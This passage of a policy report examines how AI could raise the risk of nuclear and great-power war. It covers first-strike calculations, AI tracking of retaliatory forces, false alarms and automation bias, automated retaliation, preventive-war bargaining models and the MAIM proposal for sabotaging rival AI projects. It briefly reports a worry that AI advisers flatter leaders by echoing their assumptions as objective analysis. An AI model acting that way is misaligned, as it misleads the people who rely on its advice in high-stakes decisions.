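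As long as both sides can retaliate, neither gains much by firing first. Suppose a state would suffer damage of 100 if its rival struck first, and 95 from the rival's surviving weapons if it struck first itself. Striking first would reduce its expected losses only if it were more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If a first strike could destroy enough of the rival's weapons to cut the damage to 40, that threshold would fall to 40%. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side one more reason to suspect the other of planning to strike.

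For a weaker state, firing first may barely reduce the damage it suffers, so by the same calculation it should wait, even if it fears losing every missile. It is more likely to keep its missiles ready to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, or to let field commanders fire without orders from the capital. It might also use a single weapon early, hoping to frighten its opponent into stopping. Each of these steps makes nuclear use more likely, even if nobody wants an all-out war.

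The attacker has to destroy almost everything. In the table, a hypothetical state has 50 mobile launchers, and an attack has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 61% |

At 95%, there is still a 92% chance that at least one launcher survives to fire back, so an attack would not be safe. But an enemy that can destroy nearly the whole force could frighten the defender into putting its missiles on hair-trigger alert. The 92% figure also assumes that each launcher's chance of survival is independent of the others', which may not be true. If every launcher relied on the same camouflage and AI learned to see through it, the attacker might find them all at once.

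### Can AI find submarines and mobile missiles?

Geist and Lohn (2018) argue in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* that a system for tracking an enemy's retaliatory forces only has to seem capable to be destabilising, and that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. They drew on three workshops that RAND held in 2017 for specialists in AI and nuclear security. At one, a group of mostly nuclear experts concluded that AI could track these forces. Another group, which included a leading expert on machine-generated fakes, thought states would always be able to fool the tracking software.

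Movement protects road-mobile launchers even from an attacker who knows exactly where they are when it fires. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometres after ten minutes and within 15 kilometres after half an hour, an area nine times as large. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, destroying one launcher with ballistic missiles that arrive in ten minutes takes three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones. An attack on 50 launchers would therefore take at least 150 warheads. AI can shorten the delay between seeing a launcher and firing at it, but not the missile's flight time.

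An attacker firing cruise missiles from nearby would need only one or two warheads to destroy each launcher, and from a few minutes away even conventional weapons might work. Geist and Lohn consider the conventional option especially destabilising, because a government can threaten a conventional attack much more believably than a nuclear one. But the attacker would first have to move its forces close to the launchers, where the defender could see them and conclude that it had to use its missiles or lose them. States could reduce this danger by agreeing to keep such weapons a certain distance away.

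Submarines are harder to find, because seawater blocks radar and light within a short distance. AI can pick faint patterns out of sonar recordings, but only if a sensor was close enough to record them. A day after a hunter loses contact with a submarine moving at only 5 knots, the boat could be anywhere in a circle of about 155,000 square kilometres. An attacker that misses one American Ohio-class submarine misses up to 20 missiles, each able to carry several warheads. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses future AI that could make the oceans transparent. Making them transparent would probably also require far more sensors than any navy has now, and the submarine's owner could attack the sensors or the network that connects them.

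Decoys and misleading movements could also restore a government's confidence that its missiles would survive. But deception can also encourage an attack, because a state that thinks it can make its rival's warning software miss a launch might believe it could strike first and escape retaliation.

Russia has already reacted to the fear of losing its nuclear weapons. Geist and Lohn think it returned to large missiles in silos partly because it worried about its mobile ones. It would have to launch the silo missiles before an incoming attack hit them. Russia has also developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone to get around American defences. AI was only one of its concerns, alongside missile defence and accurate conventional weapons, but these decisions show that a government may change its forces years before it knows whether a threat is real.

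### What Chinese firms claimed to see

In early March 2026, during the war on Iran, Jing'an Technology, a defence AI company in Hangzhou, claimed in a post that it had tracked four American B-2 stealth bombers and intercepted their voice communications. The Daily Herald quotes the company as saying, "In the eyes of AI, there is no absolute 'stealth'". According to Kharon, a risk research firm, the post spread widely in Chinese media before it disappeared, and Jing'an later published an edited version that left out the intercepts.

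Jing'an also said that it had combined ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in the weeks before the war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that US officials and former intelligence analysts doubted that Chinese firms could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft, but were still worried by the rise of such companies.

Wang's *How a Chinese company said it used AI to track US bomber* describes how another Chinese company, MizarVision, tried to work out where bombers were flying by using the positions of the tanker aircraft that refuelled them. An analyst who can predict where a stealth bomber has to refuel does not need to detect the bomber itself.

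The evidence about MizarVision's satellite work is stronger. Defence Industry Europe's *MizarVision publishes AI-processed satellite imagery of U.S. military assets* describes pictures of F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base and of the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford leaving Crete. American defence intelligence officials judged that Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using the company's data to plan missile and drone attacks. IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports that in May the State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision and two other Chinese firms.

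None of this suggests that anyone could disarm the United States, even though the B-2 can carry nuclear weapons. Bombers on a conventional raid meet tankers and return to known bases, whereas a submarine on a nuclear patrol stays silent and meets nobody. Reconstructing a bomber's flight afterwards is also much easier than following it closely enough to shoot it down. The claims are more useful as a test of Geist and Lohn's argument about perceptions. So far, American officials seem to have treated them as a threat to conventional forces. A government with poorer intelligence or a smaller arsenal might have taken the boast about stealth more seriously.

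### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system showed only five missiles, he expected a real attack to involve many more, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, describes Petrov's decision as a guess made on instinct, and warns that an officer who trusted the system might have started a nuclear war.

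War would not have followed automatically, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a launch and could have waited for the radar. In November 1979, American screens showed a huge Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, and no one launched. People prevented disaster in both cases, but they had separate sensors to help them. An AI system that merged all the readings into a single assessment could remove that protection while appearing to make the work easier.

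The United States is modernising its nuclear command and communications, so it has to decide where to use AI. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early-warning systems are already partly automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. However, nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Peacetime data are plentiful, but Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that they differ from the data a system would receive in a crisis, when its output would matter most.

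Better software would probably give fewer false alarms, but that might not reduce the risk if operators trust it too much, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system gives ten false alarms over some period and its operators have a 1% chance of acting on each one. The chance that they act on at least one is just under 10%. If a new system gives only one false alarm over the same period, but its operators have a 20% chance of acting on it, the risk roughly doubles. A warning system and its operators therefore have to be tested together.

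### Too much information and too little time

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner. After sensors detect it and officers check the warning, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security scholar Herbert Lin argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI could cause such a war by amplifying people's blind spots, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. On this view, keeping a person in charge does not solve the problem, because AI undermines that person's judgement.

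*The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* applies the psychology of decisions to nuclear weapons. Quist highlights two of the mechanisms it discusses in *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*. In psychic numbing, people's concern fails to grow with the number of victims, so a hundred million deaths may not feel much worse than one million. The prominence effect is the tendency to choose the option that best serves the most easily defended goal, such as national security, and to neglect other goals that people sincerely say they value.

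An AI briefing that reduced the deaths to one figure in a table of options could easily strengthen both. A briefing could also weaken both if its designers made it show what the figure meant or put the case for waiting first. Slovic and Lin base their argument on how people decide in general, since no one can study presidents under nuclear attack. Their argument is better evidence of the direction of the danger than of its size.

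An article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026) warns that AI-made fakes, including false eyewitness accounts and altered satellite data, overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions. Even a fake that fools no one takes time to check, and leaders have little time after a nuclear warning.

Leaders may also get too little new information from AI. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?*, fears that AI will repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them as if they were objective analysis. A president who thought an opponent was bluffing might ask leading questions, get agreeable answers and end up more confident without having learned anything. Human advisers flatter presidents too, but they can also disagree with one another in front of the president. The simulated advisers in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues were bad at this kind of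 disagreement.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A threat to launch a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate is weak because carrying it out would be suicidal. An automated system might make the threat more believable, because the consequences would not affect its response unless someone had programmed it to account for them. The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window has a good chance of winning, unless the other driver does the same.

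The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand. Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The Soviet Union reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter was meant to ensure retaliation after an attack, and it might even have calmed Soviet leaders, who could wait before launching if they knew that their deaths would not prevent a response.

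*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation could also help an aggressor. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that Russia has switched it on.

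In the first experiment, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one version. Automation raised their average estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat by 12.3 percentage points. It also raised their estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake by more than 13 points. The share who strongly opposed a NATO attack rose from 10.9% to 20%.

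In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and removed the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on support for attacking was no longer statistically significant. They then showed both versions to 117 members of the British parliament in October 2024. The politicians were about 9 points less likely to support an attack when the threat was automated, although they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

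That last result is odd, since in theory automation works by making a threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimate for a machine, or may have felt that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but seeing the two versions together may also have encouraged the politicians to give different answers. The evidence that automation makes people more cautious is fairly good for the public but weaker for the people who would make the decisions.

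Real governments would also have to judge whether the machine was really on, which the experiment's participants already knew. A leader who wanted the benefit of the threat without the danger could announce an automatic system and secretly keep an override. Rivals would know this, so the leader might have to prove the claim by actually giving up some control. The danger would build up with each crisis, although the benefit would last only for that crisis. A system with a 1% chance of firing by mistake in each crisis would have nearly a 10% chance of doing so at least once over ten.

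Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automated retaliation, and leaders have good reasons to avoid it, including their reluctance to give up power. Governments would be most tempted if they feared losing both their leaders and their communications in a first strike. AI could therefore make automated retaliation more attractive if it makes arsenals look more vulnerable.

### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

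Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that a growing number of studies focus on the risks of AI in the nuclear field. There are serious arguments on the other side. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp found opportunities as well as dangers in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command. They revisited that work in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

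More reliable warning systems could give leaders more time. Petrov would not have had to guess if his system had recognised reflected sunlight within seconds. A system that could show convincingly that no attack was under way would be especially valuable in a crisis. AI could also search a state's own nuclear communications for weaknesses before an enemy found them. A government that trusted its communications to survive an attack would have less need to launch on warning or to hand authority to field commanders, so it could wait for better evidence.

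The risk of using AI for a task depends more on the details of the task than on whether it involves nuclear weapons. In the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) describes lower-risk uses as ones with minimal stakes, clear tests of success, time for human review and a way to isolate the system if it fails. By this standard, software that predicts when a missile will need repairs is likely to be lower-risk, while a system that assesses an incoming attack has almost none of these features. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons, for example by helping to prevent unauthorised access.

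Geist and Lohn describe a bolder idea, in which a state shares its escalation-advice software with its rival so that both can see what would provoke that state. This might prevent misunderstandings, but it would also let the rival act as aggressively as it could without provoking a response, or look for ways to trick the software. Similarly, better intelligence calms both sides if both have it, but makes the weaker side more suspicious if only one does.

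The workshop participants expected the risk to be highest just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its limits. That seems right for both warning systems and submarine hunting. Over the next few years, AI is more likely to increase the risk of nuclear war than to reduce it, because fear of a new capability can spread before anyone has tested it, while a safer warning system helps only once its operators trust it. The increase may still be small. No public evidence shows that AI has caused a nuclear alert, and the submarines that protect most of the major arsenals remain very hard to find.

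### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the United States and China had said so together. The statement rules out a Chinese or American machine launching nuclear weapons without human approval, including the kind of automated launch threatened in Schwartz and Horowitz's experiment.

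The Biden–Xi statement covers much less than some accounts suggest. A president who approved a strike on the advice of an AI system would still be in control in the statement's sense, although Chatham House describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions. In slides for a Pugwash conference on nuclear weapons, Lin (2025) asks what "in the loop" means and divides nuclear command into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, managing the forces, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The statement addresses the decision, but not the use of AI in early warning, in targeting, or in hunting the other side's submarines.

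It is also a political statement rather than a treaty, with no definitions or inspections. Britain and France have made their own public commitments to human control, but Russia has not, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

The statement still appears to stand, as neither government is known to have withdrawn it. The American commitment also has some support in domestic law. A defence act passed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A later president could disregard the joint statement without breaking any treaty, but would have to deal with that law or change it.

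Chatham House proposes extending the agreement to all nuclear-armed states, which would be most useful if it brought in Russia. Widening the agreement to cover warning software would be harder, because no government will let a rival inspect its software. But a state can improve the information its own leader sees without a treaty. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, uses the false report about the Chinese ship to show how little a human in the loop may help. Labelling AI output and keeping the evidence attached would remedy that error, and would help with nuclear warnings too. If an alarm showed which sensors supported it, an officer in Petrov's position would not have to rely on instinct.

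## Could competition over advanced AI lead one state to attack another?

A government might attack a rival because of AI that the rival has not yet built, if it expected that AI to leave it much weaker. Several American companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at most mental tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed them. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this line to show how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. A government that believed Trump's claim and expected to lose the race would have a reason to fight before it was over.

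### How large a shift would justify an attack?

In the bargaining model's first example, the first state has a 0.5 chance of winning a war that costs each side 0.1, so war is worth 0.4 to it. If its rival's AI will soon cut that chance to 0.2, the rival will then give up at most 0.3 to avoid war (the first state's 0.2 chance of winning plus the rival's own cost of 0.1). That is less than the 0.4 the first state can expect from attacking now, so it does better to attack than to wait.

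If the AI will cut the chance only to 0.35, the later deal can be worth as much as 0.45, and the state can afford to wait. In general, it attacks if

p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub> > c<sub>A</sub> + c<sub>B</sub>

where p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are its chances of winning before and after the shift. The fall has to exceed the two sides' combined costs of war, which are 0.2 here.

The first state still needs some trust in its rival to wait. With a 0.35 chance of winning, the first state would accept 0.25 rather than fight, and a rival that had grown stronger might offer no more than that. A promise of at least 0.4 would prevent war, but only if the first state believed it.

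The condition also depends on three assumptions, each of which can be false: that the future matters more than the present, that the state foresees the shift, and that an attack would stop it.

If the shift is slow, the rival can avert war by making concessions before it happens. Suppose the years before the shift account for a seventh of the total value at stake. If the rival conceded everything during those years and the first state got a 0.3 share afterward, the first state would receive 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.3 = 0.4 of the total, the same as it would get from war. A sudden shift leaves no time for these concessions.

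Nobody can be sure that a rival's AI project will succeed, either. If it fails, the first state can still hope for a deal worth up to 0.6. It therefore gains from attacking only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the shift is coming. At exactly two-thirds, waiting is worth 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, the same as attacking.

An attack might also fail. If the state loses 0.1 by attacking and still has to accept the later deal of 0.3, it ends up with 0.2. Attacking is then better than waiting only if the chance of success is more than even.

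Nuclear weapons make the condition much harder to meet. If each side's losses from war would equal 0.6 of the prize's value, their combined losses would be 1.2 times its value, and no shift can be that large because a state's chance of winning cannot fall by more than 1. A preventive war between the United States and China makes sense in this model only if leaders think they can keep the fighting well below the nuclear level, or if they fear something worse than losing an ordinary dispute, such as being left with no deterrent.

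One of the main disputes is therefore whether AI could take away a nuclear deterrent. James Fearon, who developed this theory, contributed to a 2025 volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They reply that a mistaken fear of being disarmed would also be dangerous.

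### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the same fear could hold both sides back. They predict that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. States that expected this would see little to gain from racing ahead.

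They call this arrangement of escalating measures Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It could then secretly sabotage the project, for example by having an insider tamper with training data or hackers spoil a model's training. The next steps are open cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, then missile strikes on the data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

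Governments would have to maintain this balance. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them to say which projects they would not tolerate, to put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to find ways to check what rivals are doing.

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. But under nuclear deterrence a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to attack first, while its rival is still only building advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and say the parallel was only meant to help explain the idea. They offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel.

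That comparison supports their critics' case fairly well. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges. It delayed the nuclear programme without ending it or starting a war. Both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and eight months later they went to war with Iran, with the nuclear programme still among the disputes between them. Each escalation followed measures that had failed to settle the dispute, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

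### Would the threats work?

A threat to sabotage a project may not deter a state from starting one. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it destroyed. The state may as well try, since the sabotage could fail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because it would steer the rival away from the riskiest methods, make it spend money on defences, and reveal its intentions if it pressed on. These are real benefits, but they would only slow a race, which is less than the original proposal promised.

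To carry out the threat, a government has to know how far its rival has got. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold shows how it could overestimate or underestimate that progress. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and think it was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a better algorithm, because satellites can't photograph one. Senior US officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors needed.

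Closer spying would help, but Arnold points out that it looks much like an attempt to steal the technology. A state that feared sabotage would also have strong reason to hide its progress, perhaps behind false information. Each side might then conclude that the other was about to attack, and decide to attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. They hope governments will eventually be able to verify where chips are and inspect data centres with the help of AI. Their point about the underlying problem is fair, but a government that has prepared a sabotage plan can act on a false alarm much faster than one that has not.

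Even with perfect information, a state would still have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves gradually, with no obvious signal that it is time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose using the start of an "intelligence recursion" as the signal, when AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation builds the next. This threshold is already blurring. Rendall and colleagues note that AI coding agents have taken on a crucial role in AI engineering, and a foreign spy could hardly tell exactly when people stopped making important contributions.

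Such deterrence also depends on how fast AI advances. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out what it requires, including a level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. MIRI's David Abecassis thinks a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which would leave time to act. They also say that deterrence doesn't need an exact threshold. The United States, for example, has left vague how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that limit.

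The bargaining model suggests that if a rival's AI improves gradually, a state may never reach a point where fighting is better than taking the next deal. For example, if the AI lowers the state's chance of winning by 0.3, but in ten steps of 0.03 over many years, the rival can compensate the state a little at each step. The lack of a clear threshold for attacking weakens the threat of sabotage, as Wildeford and Delaney say, but it also weakens the case for preventive war.

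Experts also disagree about whether sabotage could succeed. A state might spread its computing across many sites or put it underground, and it can rebuild a data centre or train its model somewhere else. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that nobody can easily hide or bury them. They add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

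Both sides may be right, at different times. Sabotage looks easiest while training the best models requires a few very large sites, and it gets harder as training methods become more efficient. Sabotage also cannot remove what a company has already learned, and because a finished model is a set of files, copies can survive even if the building where it was trained is destroyed.

The last objection is that sabotage could provoke retaliation, possibly nuclear. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States could encourage that preference by threatening massive retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the bid for superintelligence the aggressive act and the sabotage self-defence. They may be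 right, but this would discourage retaliation only if the country under attack agreed, and a government that regarded its data centres as ordinary businesses almost certainly would not.

The record of cyberattacks suggests that states would tolerate milder measures, such as quiet sabotage, but these are also the most likely to only delay a project. Measures that would reliably stop it, such as missile strikes on its data centres, are the most likely to start a war. MAIM therefore works best if a rival gives up early, under light pressure, and offers little protection against one determined to continue.

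### Alternatives to sabotage

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes almost the opposite approach. Its strategy, inspired by developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, would make the United States and its AI industry resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. In the model, resilience keeps p<sub>2</sub> from falling far, so there is less reason to fight. The strategy conflicts directly with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable. If a government fortified its data centres for resilience, a rival that believed in MAIM could think it was preparing to break out.

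The leading state could also try to reassure the others. *Demonstrating Restraint* concludes that this would be hard if adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. If they were unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, promises of restraint could work much better. The arithmetic above supports this. A state that is 80% sure of a damaging shift attacks, but it waits if a promise lowers that to 60%, even though it still thinks the promise will probably fail.

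### Which side would attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025) also studied preventive attack for RAND, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

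According to the newsletter Import AI, the study lists four things that leaders would weigh: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well different preventive measures would work, the drawbacks of those measures, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. Most of these match the model, but the belief that conflict is inevitable is an addition. It is dangerous because a leader who expects to fight eventually no longer sees the losses from war as a reason to wait.

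RAND considers an attack most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. These beliefs could lead to an attack even if they were false.

The finding about monopolies makes the leader more likely to attack. This may seem surprising, but the condition also applies to a state that is ahead. Suppose AGI has raised the leader's chance of winning to 0.8, and a rival about to catch up will bring it back to 0.5. War now is worth 0.7 to the leader, more than the 0.6 it would get from the best later deal. Unlike a follower, the leader has built AGI, so it knows that AGI is possible and what it can do, and its new weapons may reduce its losses from fighting. A state trying to prevent the first AGI would have to attack a stronger rival over a technology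 that did not yet exist.

Past cases only partly support the idea that a state would attack to stop a rival from gaining a powerful technology. The United States was the sole nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered strikes on China's nuclear sites, but President Johnson's government decided to let the Chinese test go ahead. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but it expected a single air raid to be enough, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A state attacking American or Chinese AI would face a nuclear-armed enemy and could not expect one raid to be enough.

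Rendall and colleagues add that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine either power going to war over activity that seems harmless. They think this could change if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Faster research magnifies a small lead. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. If research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. A rival might still close the gap by stealing the leading model. A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article counts such theft as sabotage because it shrinks the lead. Theft is surely less likely than a missile strike to start a war.

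There is little experimental evidence on any of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, describes exercises set after the arrival of AGI, in which participants advised the American government. Those who thought AGI gave a decisive advantage to whoever had it first favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The result fits Burdette and Demelash's conditions, although people who were already hawkish may also have been quicker to believe in the advantage.

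The risk that competition over advanced AI could lead to an attack creates a difficult choice for anyone who warns governments about the technology. Import AI asks whether it is wise to convince leaders that AI will change the world, because convinced leaders are the most likely to attack. But leaders who know little about AI would also do little to prevent an accident with superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues consider the graver danger.

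### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan may be the clearest target in this competition because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including those that Nvidia designs for AI. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force.

Many people in Taiwan call the island's chip factories a "silicon shield" because they give China reasons not to attack. China's own economy relies on chips from Taiwan, and an invader would be unlikely to capture working factories, since they depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who could leave or refuse to work. The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan because American technology companies cannot do without its chips.

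The same dependence could make an attack tempting. If Chinese leaders feared an American lead in AI, cutting off TSMC would slow American progress without striking American soil, and would require far fewer targets than the hundreds Mazarr describes. But the chips already installed in American data centres would keep working for years. To prevent a decisive American lead, China would therefore have to attack long before it emerged, when nobody could be confident that it was coming.

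American policy is also changing how much China and the United States would lose if TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped. Since October 2022, export controls have prevented TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose. TSMC has also begun making advanced chips in Arizona, which will gradually reduce what the United States has to lose.

Both changes weaken the shield. Suppose that, on a scale where winning is worth 1, a war over Taiwan would cause the two powers combined losses of 0.3, including 0.1 from lost chips, and that China expects its chance of winning to fall by 0.25 if it waits. It waits, because the fall is smaller than the combined losses. Without the chip losses, the combined losses are only 0.2, and China attacks. But if America made its own chips, an attack on Taiwan could not hold it back, so China would have one less motive to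 attack. The most dangerous period would be the years before America could do so, if Beijing came to believe that it had to use its leverage soon or lose it.

Chips are probably a secondary influence, whether they make war more or less likely. The dispute over Taiwan dates from 1949, and when China fired missiles into the sea near the island in 1995 and 1996, the immediate quarrel was over the Taiwanese president's visit to the United States. The danger of nuclear war should also matter more to both governments than any loss of chips. Rendall and colleagues claim only that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

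### How Washington and Beijing have acted

American export controls are the closest thing to a preventive measure that either government has openly taken. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that in some technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". The controls on AI chips followed three weeks later. Like a preventive attack, they are meant to limit a rival's future strength, but without force. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China went further and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

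Other decisions fit poorly with a belief in a winner-takes-all race. In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. A government that expected AI to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it, even though supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. According to CNAS (2026), Washington was still debating as of September 2026 whether and how to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

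Xi Jinping accused Western countries in March 2023 of "containment, encirclement and suppression", so Chinese leaders see hostile intent behind such policies. They have responded mostly by investing in Chinese chipmakers and restricting exports of minerals that American manufacturers need. China's 2017 AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030, but a major government programme in 2025 focused on spreading AI through the economy. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

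Public statements are weak evidence about plans for a surprise attack. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied most of Japan's oil, cut it off. Japan kept negotiating into December, when it attacked Pearl Harbor. Its oil reserves were running down, and its leaders had concluded that they would never again be as ready to fight. The difference that matters most in the model is that China's leaders have reason to expect waiting to help them, because China's chip industry is growing and its AI companies are close behind the American ones.

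If they are right, the United States is the state whose lead is shrinking. In RAND's analysis, it is also the more likely attacker if it builds AGI first. Policy analysts in Washington now discuss this possibility. Press coverage of *Superpowers and AGI*, a report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS (2026), focused on possible American strikes on Chinese data centres in an extreme case. The report treats this as a contingency, and neither government is known to have threatened the other's data centres. Stokes also argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and that the longer this took, the more time its rival would have to adapt or bargain instead of attacking.

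## How large is the added risk of war, and how do security analysts assess it?

AI could lead to war in all of these ways without making war much more likely. To judge how much risk it adds, analysts first need to know how often states go to war without it.

### How often states go to war

The Correlates of War project, whose data many political scientists use, counts fighting between states as an interstate war if it kills at least 1,000 troops within a year. Version 4 of its list contains 95 such wars between 1816 and 2007. Of these, 38 began after 1945, or about six per decade. The project also lists more than 2,000 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another, so most disputes end without war.

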